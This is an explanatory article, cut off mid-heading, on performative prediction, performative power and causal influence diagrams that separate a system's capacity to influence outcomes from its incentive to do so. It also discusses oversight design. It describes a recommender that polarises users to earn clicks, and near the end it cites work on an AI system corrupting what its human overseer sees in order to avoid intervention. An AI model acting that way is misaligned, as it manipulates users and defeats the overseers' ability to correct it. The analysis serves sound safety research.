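# Capacity to influence outcomes versus incentive to influence them in causal models of agents

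## What is the difference between being able to influence an outcome and having a reason to?

Being able to influence an outcome and having a reason to are separate properties, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety use one set of tools to measure how much a system's outputs could change the world, whatever the system is for, and another to work out what its objective rewards. The two properties are easiest to confuse in forecasting, because people act on forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consider the published probability when deciding whether to withdraw their money. A high probability leads some of them to withdraw it, and if enough do,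 the bank fails.

A forecaster has steering capacity if a different forecast could have led to a different outcome. This depends on how many depositors read the newspaper, how far they trust it, and how nervous they already are. It would be the same whether the figure came from a careful economist or a random number generator. The forecaster has a stake in the outcome if the forecaster's score depends on the outcome that the forecast could change. This depends on what the newspaper has chosen to reward.

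The bank run is an old example, and in its original form nobody needs a stake in the outcome. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a sound bank that collapses after a false rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. He contrasted it with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction alters. The newspaper's forecast is closer to the version described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), in which the rumour is about how much the other depositors are about to withdraw. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) breaks the run into steps: one depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws, which makes the next depositor more likely to believe it, and so on until the withdrawals break the bank. To test whether the belief caused the collapse, he asks what would have happened under a different belief, which tests only for the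 capacity to influence the outcome.

### The bank as a causal model

A causal graph represents the story as nodes, which are variables, and arrows, which run from causes to their effects and never form a loop. For the bank, the nodes are the state of its accounts, the forecast, the withdrawals and the run. Arrows go from the accounts to the forecast, because the forecaster reads them, and from the accounts to the withdrawals, because some depositors hear about them without the forecast. Arrows also go from the forecast to the withdrawals and from the withdrawals to the run. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, take the meaning of the arrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for whom an outside intervention on a node affects the nodes downstream of it but not those upstream.

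An intervention, written do(F = p), sets the forecast F to p, overriding whatever would normally determine it. This differs from observing days when the forecast is p. Runs are more common on days with high forecasts partly because bad accounts cause both. If someone prints a high forecast on a day when the accounts are good, the forecast must have caused any extra withdrawals.

A structural causal model supplies the machinery behind the arrows. In the definition that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, adopt from Pearl, it has four parts:

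- endogenous variables, which are the nodes of the graph;
- exogenous variables, one for each node, which stand for everything the model leaves out (the mood of the depositors, say);
- a function for each node, which computes its value from its parents in the graph and its own exogenous variable;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables, so their values determine every other variable. To intervene on the forecast, we replace its function with the constant p, leave every other function unchanged and recalculate. The resulting withdrawals are the potential outcome under p, written W_p. Because the exogenous variables keep their values, the comparison is between the same depositors on the same morning with two different newspapers. Only one version of that morning happens,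 so an investigator has to infer the other from data.

The newspaper has steering capacity if it could have printed some forecast p for which the potential outcome W_p differs from what the depositors would otherwise have done. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) build their measure of a firm's power over its users from such differences, and they point out that an investigator can estimate it without knowing the firm's objective.

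### Adding the objective

A causal influence diagram adds an agent's objective to a causal model by dividing the nodes into three kinds. A decision node is a variable that the agent sets, so the model does not give it a function in advance. A utility node holds a number that the agent tries to make large. The remaining nodes are ordinary variables. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe before it decides. A policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing a decision based on those observations. Once a policy supplies the decision node's missing function, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions work as before. A policy is optimal if it achieves the highest expected total utility.

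In the bank's diagram, the forecast becomes a decision node, and a new utility node, the score, receives arrows from the forecast and the run. Capacity requires a path along the arrows from the forecast to the run, and stake requires one from the run to the score. A missing path rules out the corresponding property, but having the path doesn't guarantee it, because changing the variable at the start of an arrow may not change the one at the end.

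In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw a predictor as a decision-maker. The predictor is trained by supervised learning, the standard method in which a program adjusts itself to reproduce known answers, called labels, to a set of example questions. In the diagram, the agent observes a question, its decision is the answer, and its utility is accuracy, meaning how well the answer matches the label. Everitt and colleagues concede that this utility is "a kind of fiction", because after training the program runs with fixed parameters and receives no reward. But they argue that the program still behaves as if it were optimising the training reward, so the diagram can be used to predict what it will do. They take this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. They accept that it can hide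 things, such as the errors of a system with limited rationality.

Their diagram of supervised learning has no arrow from the answer to the label, because the labels do not depend on what the program answers. After release, the program still acts as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, whether or not they do. The situation is different if the labels are created after the program answers. Suppose that the developers of a stock-price predictor take their labels from the market after traders have acted on its predictions. The predictor predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the traders believe it, the company goes bankrupt, and the prediction gets a perfect score. There is now a causal path from the answer, through its effect on the world, to the score.

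### Scoring a probability

Accuracy needs a definition when the forecast is a probability. A scoring rule awards S(p, i) to a forecaster who reports the distribution p when outcome i occurs. If the forecaster's real belief is q, write S(p, q) for the score it expects, which is the average of S(p, i) with each outcome weighted by its probability under q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q,

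so that no report does better in expectation than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic rule awards log p_i, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Developers train large language models on the negative of this score, under the name of cross-entropy loss. The quadratic rule awards 2p_i minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities, and is equivalent to the well-known Brier score.

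Geometry explains why a forecaster can't improve its expected score by lying under a proper scoring rule. A theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, which Oesterheld and colleagues restate, implies that an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against its belief, is a convex curve, like a bowl. If the forecaster believes q but reports p, its expected score is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. That line never rises above the curve, and reporting q gives the height of the curve itself, so the forecaster can do no better than report q.

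That argument assumes that q stays fixed as p varies. A published forecast of a bank run can violate this assumption, because the forecast affects the probability of a run. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest when a run is as likely as not and highest when the outcome is certain either way. A forecaster that can influence the probability can therefore raise its expected score by pushing that probability toward 0 or 1.

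### Forecasts that change their target

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it changes the distribution of what it predicts. In their example, a lender judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their main tool is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a predictive model with parameters θ. They note that, in causal inference terms, D(θ) can be interpreted as the result of a do-intervention that sets the model to θ. The older theory of supervised learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

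A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of traffic reports, where news of a clear road leads drivers to fill it. It contrasts this with video recommendations, where a site displays the video it expects a visitor to like and so makes a click more likely.

Let f(p) be the probability of a run once depositors have read a published forecast p. The forecast is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast necessarily invalidates it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists whenever f is continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell Simon's argument using a square. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge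 must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. The counterpart for a whole model is performative stability, which means that the model already does best on the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data gives no reason to change it.

This technical sense of "self-fulfilling" is wider than the everyday one. Merton required the initial belief to be false, and Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must mistake their own effect for a fact that already existed. A fixed point requires neither. A correct forecast of Halley's comet is a fixed point because f is constant, so a published forecast coming true is no evidence that it influenced the outcome. There can also be several fixed points. A forecast that a bank will survive may keep depositors calm, while a forecast that it will fail may cause a run, and both would be accurate.

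### Four combinations

The newspaper controls both capacity and incentive. Printing the forecast allows it to influence the outcome, and paying the forecaster for accuracy gives them a reason to influence it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give a more everyday example in which Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn and cares how green the grass is. Their story includes three of the four combinations of having or lacking capacity and incentive. The fourth could be a wet pavement beside the lawn, which Mr Jones can cause by watering but has no reason to want.

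| Capacity | Stake | The bank forecaster | Mr Jones and his sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The newspaper prints the forecast and pays for accuracy | The grass: watering changes it, and he wants it green |
| Yes | No | The newspaper prints the forecast and pays a flat fee | The pavement: watering wets it, and he does not care |
| No | Yes | The newspaper keeps the forecast sealed until the bank's fate is known, then pays for accuracy | The weather: he would like to control it, and cannot |
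| No | No | The newspaper keeps the forecast sealed and pays a flat fee | The delivery of his morning paper: watering does not affect it, and it does nothing for the grass |

A forecaster has a reason to steer an outcome that it can act on only if it both has a stake in the outcome and can influence it. In the formal literature, this case is called an instrumental control incentive. A variable has positive value of control if a decision-maker would gain from setting it, whether or not the decision-maker can.

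Designers can deliberately separate the ability to influence an outcome from the incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues analyse the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering design by Stuart Armstrong that tosses a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is zero regardless. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and rewards the system accordingly. The system therefore never has the incentive and the ability at the same time. Ordinary supervised learning separates them in much the same way, but over time. The model is scored against fixed labels during training, and people read its outputs only after release, when it is no longer scored. This separation disappears if developers choose between models by how each one scored once people were acting on its forecasts.

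### Where the two lines of work come from

Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decisions. Ronald Howard asked in 1966 what a piece of information is worth to a decision-maker, and in 1984 he and James Matheson introduced the diagrams. Ross Shachter added the value of control in 1986. The arrows in these diagrams did not generally represent causes. In the 1990s, David Heckerman and Shachter required that whatever a decision affects lie downstream of it, and in 2002 Philip Dawid added structural functions for the nodes. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) names Dawid's functional diagrams and a form due to Howard as forerunners of its own model. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use the diagrams to predict behaviour rather than to aid decisions, starting from the objective that developers gave a machine-learning system. Their graphical tests can establish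 whether an incentive is possible, but they don't measure its strength, and they require a known causal structure.

Performative prediction took its question from the social sciences and its methods from machine learning theory. Perdomo and colleagues started from a practical problem, that engineers must keep retraining their models because the data drifts, and showed how to treat the part of the drift that the model itself causes. Two years later, Hardt and colleagues shifted the focus from the model's errors to a platform's power over its users. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, finds that the distribution map is broad enough to cover several related problems, including the delayed effects of fairness rules on a population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how much a forecaster can learn about a population from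 a sample of people who are themselves reacting to its predictions. In their worst case, the sample reacts in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them false.

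## How is a predictor's capacity to steer outcomes measured?

Hardt and colleagues measure steering capacity by looking for the one action that would change people most, and recording how much it would change them on average. They call the result performative power and define it as

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the population of people who deal with the firm. F is the set of actions open to the firm, usually predictive models it could deploy. The data point z(u) describes person u as things stand, and z_f(u) is the potential outcome for the same person if the firm took action f. The metric dist gives the distance between the two. E averages over the randomness in the potential outcomes, and the sum averages over people. The supremum is the largest of these averages across the actions in F, or the value they approach if no action reaches it.

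The formula measures each person's change before averaging, so opposite changes do not cancel. If a new forecast makes fifty depositors withdraw and persuades fifty others to stay, the number of withdrawals is the same as before, but P counts a hundred changes.

### One bank, several values

Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors, 400 of whom read the newspaper, and the newspaper can print one of five forecasts. These numbers are invented.

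| Published probability of a run | Depositors who withdraw |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 35 |
| 40% | 120 |
| 80% | 220 |

Suppose also that only readers react to the forecast, and that anyone who withdraws at one forecast would also withdraw at a higher one. Let z(u) be 1 if depositor u withdraws and 0 if not, and let the distance be the absolute difference. Today's forecast is 5%. Printing 80% instead would have the largest effect, changing the behaviour of 200 of the 1,000 depositors, so P = 200/1,000 = 0.20.

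P depends on the choice of population U. If U contains only the newspaper's readers, the same 200 changes give P = 200/400 = 0.50. This average suits an investigator worried about the newspaper's influence on its readers, but one worried about the bank would average over all the depositors.

P depends on which actions the predictor can take. Suppose the editor forbids any change of more than five percentage points in a day. The largest possible effect is then 15 extra withdrawals, and P falls to 0.015. Adding actions can raise P but cannot lower it. The newspaper would gain actions if it could send each reader a separate forecast, because it could then choose the number that moved that reader most. Hardt and colleagues prove, for a model in which people adjust themselves to win a favourable decision, that a firm that can fully personalise its decisions can move each person as far as possible.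 A single rule for everyone usually cannot do this.

P depends on what z(u) records. If the 200 depositors have £5,000 each and z(u) records the money withdrawn, P is £1,000 per depositor. If z(u) instead records whether u's bank has failed, and the bank fails once 150 people withdraw, the 80% forecast changes every depositor's data point, so P = 1. With this second metric, P = 0 under the editor's five-point rule.

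P depends on the current forecast. Suppose that today's forecast is 40% instead of 5%. Printing 80% would now add 100 withdrawals and printing 0% would prevent 110, so P = 0.11. The newspaper, its readers and the available forecasts haven't changed, but P is little more than half its earlier value because the newspaper now starts near the middle of its range. A lemma of Hardt and colleagues limits how misleading this can be. The populations that result from any two actions in the set differ by at most 2P, which here is 0.22, and those that result from the two extreme forecasts differ by 0.21.

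The current state may also include the effects of earlier actions. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which the feed algorithm of the social network X made users' political opinions more conservative, and the shift persisted after the algorithm was switched off. An investigator who used those shifted opinions as the baseline would leave out the influence the platform had already had.

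### No objective, and only a lower bound

The formula has no term for the firm's objective, so changing how the newspaper pays its forecaster would leave P at 0.20, as long as today's forecast and the list of permitted forecasts stayed the same. The objective can still affect P if the investigator uses it to decide which actions are permitted. In their model of two competing firms, for example, Hardt and colleagues permit only actions that do not lose the firm money, and under that restriction competition reduces each firm's power to zero.

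Since P is the largest effect of any action in the set, the measured effect of any one feasible action is a lower bound on P. This makes P practical to study, because an investigator need not find the firm's most powerful action. But a small measured effect is poor evidence of small capacity. Someone who tested only the 10% forecast would find an effect of 0.015 and could conclude only that P is at least 0.015, when it is 0.20.

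An upper bound has to cover actions that nobody has tried, so it requires a theory of how people respond. Hardt and colleagues have one for people who change themselves to get a favourable decision, such as video makers who alter their videos to rank higher. Nobody in the model spends more on such changes than the decision is worth to them. This gives

P ≤ 2LΔγ,

where Δγ is the value of a favourable decision over the person's best alternative, and L is the greatest distance that one unit of spending can buy. The 2 is there because a person may already have spent up to Δγ moving in one direction, and a new rule may draw them equally far in the other. A firm whose service is no better than the alternatives has no power in this model.

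Small effects are also hard to detect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents a test that deliberately varies predictions to detect whether they change outcomes. In its simulations, ten instances per group were enough to detect a large effect reliably, but 10,000 were not enough when the effect was close to zero.

### Swapping two items

Researchers had measured what happens when two items on a web page swap places long before anyone defined performative power. The discrete display design of Hardt and colleagues turns such a measurement into a lower bound on P. In this design, a page has two slots, the first more prominent than the second. The platform's model scores every item for each viewer, and the page displays the two highest-scoring items in order.

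1. Let z(u) be a list of the probabilities that viewer u consumes each item, or nothing at all. The distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences.
2. Find the viewer for whom the gap between the two highest scores is widest, and call that gap δ. Let the action set contain every scoring model whose scores are all within δ of the current ones.
3. This set includes a model that swaps the top two items for every viewer at once. P is at least as large as the effect of using that model.
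4. Ignore every item except the one that began in the first slot. Dropping the other differences can only make the distance smaller, so P is at least the average change in consumption of that one item.
5. Take this average change from a study of display position.

The last step needs an assumption, because the studies estimate the effect of changing one viewer's page while the model in step 3 changes everyone's. Hardt and colleagues assume that what a viewer consumes depends only on what the platform displays to that viewer.

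This is plausible for search advertisements, and they apply the design to a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared advertisements that narrowly won the first slot with those that narrowly missed it. The first slot added 0.0048 clicks per display, so P is at least 0.0048 if each search counts as a viewer. The average click rate in the second slot was about 0.023, so the higher position raised clicks by 21%.

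The assumption fails badly for a bank run. Suppose an experimenter sends a forecast of 80% to a few depositors chosen at random, and the usual forecast to everybody else. The experiment would measure how those few people react, but would miss most of what happens when everyone reads the 80% forecast, sees the queue outside the bank and joins it. When people respond to one another, estimating capacity requires either an experiment on whole groups or a model of how they interact. *Platform-Induced Coordination* models these interactions for a platform that chooses which users can observe which others. Users want to act as others do, and two extreme networks set the limits of the collective action that the platform can bring about.

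### An experiment on search results

Search engines rank links by predicting which will be useful to the person searching. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much the ranking itself affects what people click. They were interested in the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down the list of results and put its own products in a prominent box.

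The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they imitated changes to it with a browser extension, Powermeter. Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement, which it kept if the participant repeated the search. It used seven arrangements on Google: the original page as a control, three swaps among the top three results, and three versions that hid the shopping box, with or without the advertisements and a swap. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

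Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after data cleaning. The first result on Google received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when swapped with the second. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points. If the outcome is clicks on the first result and the action set is these arrangements, P is therefore at least 0.27. The table gives the reductions as shares of the clicks the result would otherwise have received.

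| Change to the page | Google searches included | Clicks lost by the result |
|---|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | All | 44% |
| First result moves down two places | All | More than 50% |
| Second result moves down one place | All | 39% |
| Shopping box appears above or beside the first result | Those with a shopping box | 23% |
| Shopping box and advertisements appear | Those with a shopping box | 44% |
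| Shopping box appears and first result moves down one place | Those with a shopping box | 53% |
| Box and advertisements appear and first result moves down one place | Those with a shopping box | 66% |

For the last four rows, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the page without the shopping box as the baseline and Google's real page as the change, because their extension could hide things but not add them. These rows also come from a small population, since only 3.2% of the recorded events involved a shopping box.

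Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average, in every arrangement. A search engine that judged its ranking by the clicks it received would thus find each of these rankings nearly confirmed. (There were signs that Google's order was better than the others: its usual first result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did there.)

To apply the findings to the antitrust case, the researchers changed the population from searches to visits to a rival's website. Suppose that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, and that the site is among the top two results for 70% of those. If changing the arrangement of results removes about 53% of these clicks, a figure that allows for a smaller effect in second place, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's referrals. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but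 the 70% is an assumption.

Random assignment makes the comparison between arrangements credible for these participants. It is less certain that the result holds for other people, because the researchers recruited participants they could reach personally. However, the Commission reported an effect of similar size for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom. The results for Bing are based on only about 600 searches.

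### AI summaries above the results

Google has since added an AI-generated summary, the AI Overview, to many of its search pages. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of these summaries with another browser extension. They followed 1,065 people in the United States for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. One randomly chosen group saw Google as usual. For a second group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For a third, it redirected searches to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many people dropped out of that group that Agarwal and Sen treat its results as exploratory.

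Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results when the summary was shown and 0.61 when the extension removed it, so the summaries reduced these clicks by 38%. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. They don't use the term performative power, but Google could feasibly hide the summaries, so the effect of hiding them is a lower bound on P. Measured in clicks, with today's page as the baseline, the bound is 0.23 per search that triggers a summary. Averaged over all searches, it is about 0.10, because the extension made no detectable difference to searches without one.

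Two other studies address the question without an experiment. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. The paper rightly makes no causal claim, because the searches that trigger a summary may be ones where people would have clicked less anyway. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates a causal effect from observational data and finds that the summaries substantially reduced search traffic to the English Wikipedia. Its estimates average over many searches that never displayed a summary, so they are probably smaller than the effect on the searches that did.

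### Persuasion on request

A chatbot has more possible actions than a forecaster who can publish only a number, because it can write anything and respond to what people say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much such a system can change people's opinions in a conversation of about fourteen minutes. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

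In the first experiment, champion-level debaters who had researched the issues in advance moved opinions by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The fourth experiment offered participants a £1 bonus and the chance to give some of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

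In terms of performative power, the population is the participants, the current state is how they would have answered after the neutral chat, and the action is replacing that chat with a persuasive one. The average shift is a lower bound on P, because any participants whom the arguments pushed in the opposite direction would lower the average but increase P.

The action set again mattered a great deal, as did the date of measurement. When the researchers held the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

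These results are not evidence that the systems had a reason to change anyone's mind. The researchers told them to persuade and specified the strategy. Two models that sent identical messages would get identical results in this experiment, even if one developer had rewarded its model for changing opinions and the other had rewarded only accurate text prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work on chatbots that influence political attitudes without being told to persuade, but such influence would still only show the effect of their output.

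### Counting distinguishable outcomes

Empowerment is an older measure of capacity, and it too ignores the agent's goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat the world as a communication channel. The agent "sends" an action and the world "returns" a later state. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

max over p(a) of I(A; S),

where A is the action, S is the later state, and p(a) is a probability distribution over actions. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the later state reveals about which action the agent took. If every action leads to a certain and different state, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

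The newspaper's five possible forecasts lead to five different numbers of withdrawals, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Empowerment is the same whether today's forecast is 5% or 40%, whereas P fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Empowerment can depend on the agent's situation, but it does not compare each action with the agent's current one.

Empowerment also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. It is one bit for a choice between two forecasts that lead to exactly 20 and exactly 21 withdrawals, and also one bit if they lead to exactly 20 and exactly 220. The corresponding values of P are 0.001 and 0.20. Empowerment does fall when the forecasts' effects are less reliable. If a low forecast leads to a run one time in ten and a high forecast nine times in ten, the newspaper's choice between them gives only 0.53 bits.

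In the original definition of empowerment, S is what the agent itself later perceives. A newspaper that never learned what happened to the bank would therefore have no empowerment, even if its forecast had frightened many depositors. Performative power is a better measure of a forecast's effect on other people.

### Direction, harm and use

P would be 0.20 whether the newspaper could frighten 200 of the 1,000 depositors into withdrawing or calm 200 who were about to withdraw, because P is a distance and has no sign. To learn whether the newspaper can increase or reduce withdrawals, an investigator has to look at the effect of each action separately.

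A high value doesn't establish harm either. Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as a "potential for harm to users" and say that showing actual harm takes further argument. One way is to choose a metric that tracks people's interests, such as the burden of adjusting to a firm's rules. But somebody must still decide whose interests to count. For example, in Agarwal and Sen's study, removing the AI summaries made no measurable difference to participants' satisfaction with their searches, but the websites below the summaries received many more visits.

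Finally, the supremum covers actions the firm may never take. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the definition can be used to assess what a platform could do or to measure what it has already done, depending on which actions the investigator includes. A newspaper with a power of 0.20 may print a forecast of 5% every morning for years, and its power will be 0.20 throughout.

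## When does an objective give a system a reason to influence a variable?

A system has a reason to influence a variable only if it has both the capacity to influence it and a stake in doing so. A newspaper that could add 200 withdrawals with one forecast may have nothing to gain from it. Everitt and colleagues defined this combination of capacity and stake precisely as the instrumental control incentive. One of their main examples is an algorithm that chooses posts for a social media user. Its designers reward it for clicks because they want it to find posts that suit the user, but they don't want it to change the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get.

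Suppose the user starts out moderate. The algorithm can show calm posts, which leave the user moderate, or angry posts, which polarise the user. The table gives invented numbers for the expected clicks per visit.

| Posts shown | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 3 |
| Angry | 4 | 8 |

Only two of the four cells can occur, because the posts determine the user's opinion. Calm posts get 5 clicks from a user who stays moderate, and angry posts get 8 from a user they have polarised. An algorithm that maximises clicks therefore shows angry posts.

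### Would setting the variable help?

Value of control is the older concept. A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could earn more by also setting X directly than it can through its decision alone:

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g].

Here π is the agent's policy, U is its total utility, and g is a function the agent chooses to replace the usual one for X. The function g can use only the inputs that X already has in the graph.

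*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing how a hidden coin has landed and 0 otherwise. The player can expect to earn 0.5. If the player could place the coin heads up, the guess would always be right, so control of the coin is worth another 0.5, even if the player has no way of touching it.

Value of control can be a poor guide to behaviour because a system may stand to gain from a change it cannot bring about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to cause it. The example is part of a criticism of *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which treated positive value of control as an incentive and called it an intervention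 incentive.

An agent can also value control of a variable because of the information it carries. Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, say that Mr Jones might like to control the weather forecast to make it more accurate, which would help him water his lawn on the right days. He would gain nothing from controlling the arrival of his newspaper, because it doesn't affect the grass.

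Value of control can also be zero for a variable that the agent is already exploiting. The recommender would gain nothing from setting the user's opinion directly, because it already gets 8 clicks, the highest number in the table. But it gets 8 only because its posts polarise the user. A test for incentives has to find an incentive in this case but not in the chess program's.

### Utility through one variable

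The working group explains the test by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. If changing the first copy would change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Let the agent's policy make its usual decision.
2. Work out X_d, the value that X would have taken if the decision had been d.
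3. Give X that value, keep the usual decision everywhere else, and recalculate the utility. Call the result U_{X_d}.

U_{X_d} is a nested counterfactual because it puts the answer to one what-if question inside another. Comparing U_{X_d} with U means comparing two versions of the same visit by the same user.

In the recommender's case, X is the user's opinion and the usual decision is to show angry posts. If the algorithm had shown calm posts, the user would have stayed moderate. Step 3 therefore combines angry posts with a moderate user, which earns 4 clicks instead of 8. Nobody could test this combination on a real user, because the angry posts would polarise the user. The algorithm gains the other 4 clicks through its effect on the user's opinion. In causal inference, this kind of gain is called a natural indirect effect.

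In the full definition, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some context pa and some alternative decision d such that

E_{π\*}[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_{π\*}[U | pa].

The context pa is whatever the agent has observed before deciding, and it must be one that can occur with positive probability.

An instrumental control incentive requires the condition to hold for every optimal policy, so a single exception rules it out. Suppose the algorithm could also show sports posts, which leave the user moderate and earn 8 clicks from moderate and polarised users alike. Showing sports posts would then be an optimal policy, and its reward would not depend on the user's opinion. The algorithm would therefore have no instrumental control incentive on opinion, although it might still show angry posts, which would earn just as many clicks.

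Because the definition uses "≠", it also counts effects that the agent would prefer to avoid. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Suppose that doing so raises the average mark by 10 points, because students can replay the lecture, but lowers it by 4 because fewer of them attend. Putting it online is still the best decision, with a net gain of 6 points. If attendance stayed as it would be for a lecture in person, the gain would be 10. Because the two gains differ, the lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance, even though the best decision lowers attendance and the lecturer would rather it didn't.

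An instrumental control incentive is therefore not quite the same as an intention. Carey proposes a test to tell them apart, which checks whether the agent's chosen policy would do no better than an alternative if it lost its effect on the variable. Without their effect on opinion, angry posts would earn 4 clicks, fewer than the 5 that calm posts earn, so the recommender shows angry posts in order to polarise the user. The online lecture would be even better without its effect on attendance, so lowering attendance is not part of the lecturer's reason for choosing it.

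### The path criterion

An analyst can often draw a causal influence diagram without knowing the numerical values in the model. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. X may itself be that utility node.

A model here is a diagram plus a full set of functions and probabilities. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. If the path is missing, no model with that diagram has the incentive.

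If no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, the system has no incentive to influence X. This is because a path from the decision to X and a path from X to utility would together form such a path, so at least one of them must be missing.

- If there is no path from the decision to X, the agent lacks the capacity to influence X. X would have had the same value under any decision, so X_d = X. Step 3 replaces X with its own value, and utility stays the same.
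- If there is no path from X to utility, the agent has no stake in X. X_d may differ from X, but no utility node depends on X, even indirectly. Utility again stays the same.

Either way, U_{X_d} = U for every setting of the exogenous variables, so their expected values are equal in every context. For the bank forecaster, sealing the forecast removes the first path and paying a flat fee removes the second.

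To prove the other direction, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram that has the path and build a model in which the incentive is present. The decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Utility therefore equals the decision, and the only optimal choice is 1. If the decision stayed at 1 but X took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, every later variable on the path, including utility, would be 0. Since such a model exists for every diagram with the path, no criterion based on the diagram alone can improve on this one.

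But that model was chosen to make the incentive appear, and a real system with the same diagram may lack it. Adding sports posts to the recommender removed the incentive without removing any arrows from the diagram. Carey notes that researchers have not yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it.

The criterion also doesn't distinguish between kinds of influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an earlier definition of intention has the same path criterion as the instrumental control incentive, and Carey proves the same for his own test. The criterion therefore doesn't separate the lecturer from the recommender, though only the recommender acts in order to change the variable in question. *The Veto Variable* (2026) raises a similar problem about AI systems under human oversight. A system can influence whether its overseer intervenes by behaving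 well where the overseer can see it, or by corrupting what the overseer sees. In both cases the path runs through the overseer's observations, so the criterion doesn't distinguish honest influence from manipulation.

### Response incentives

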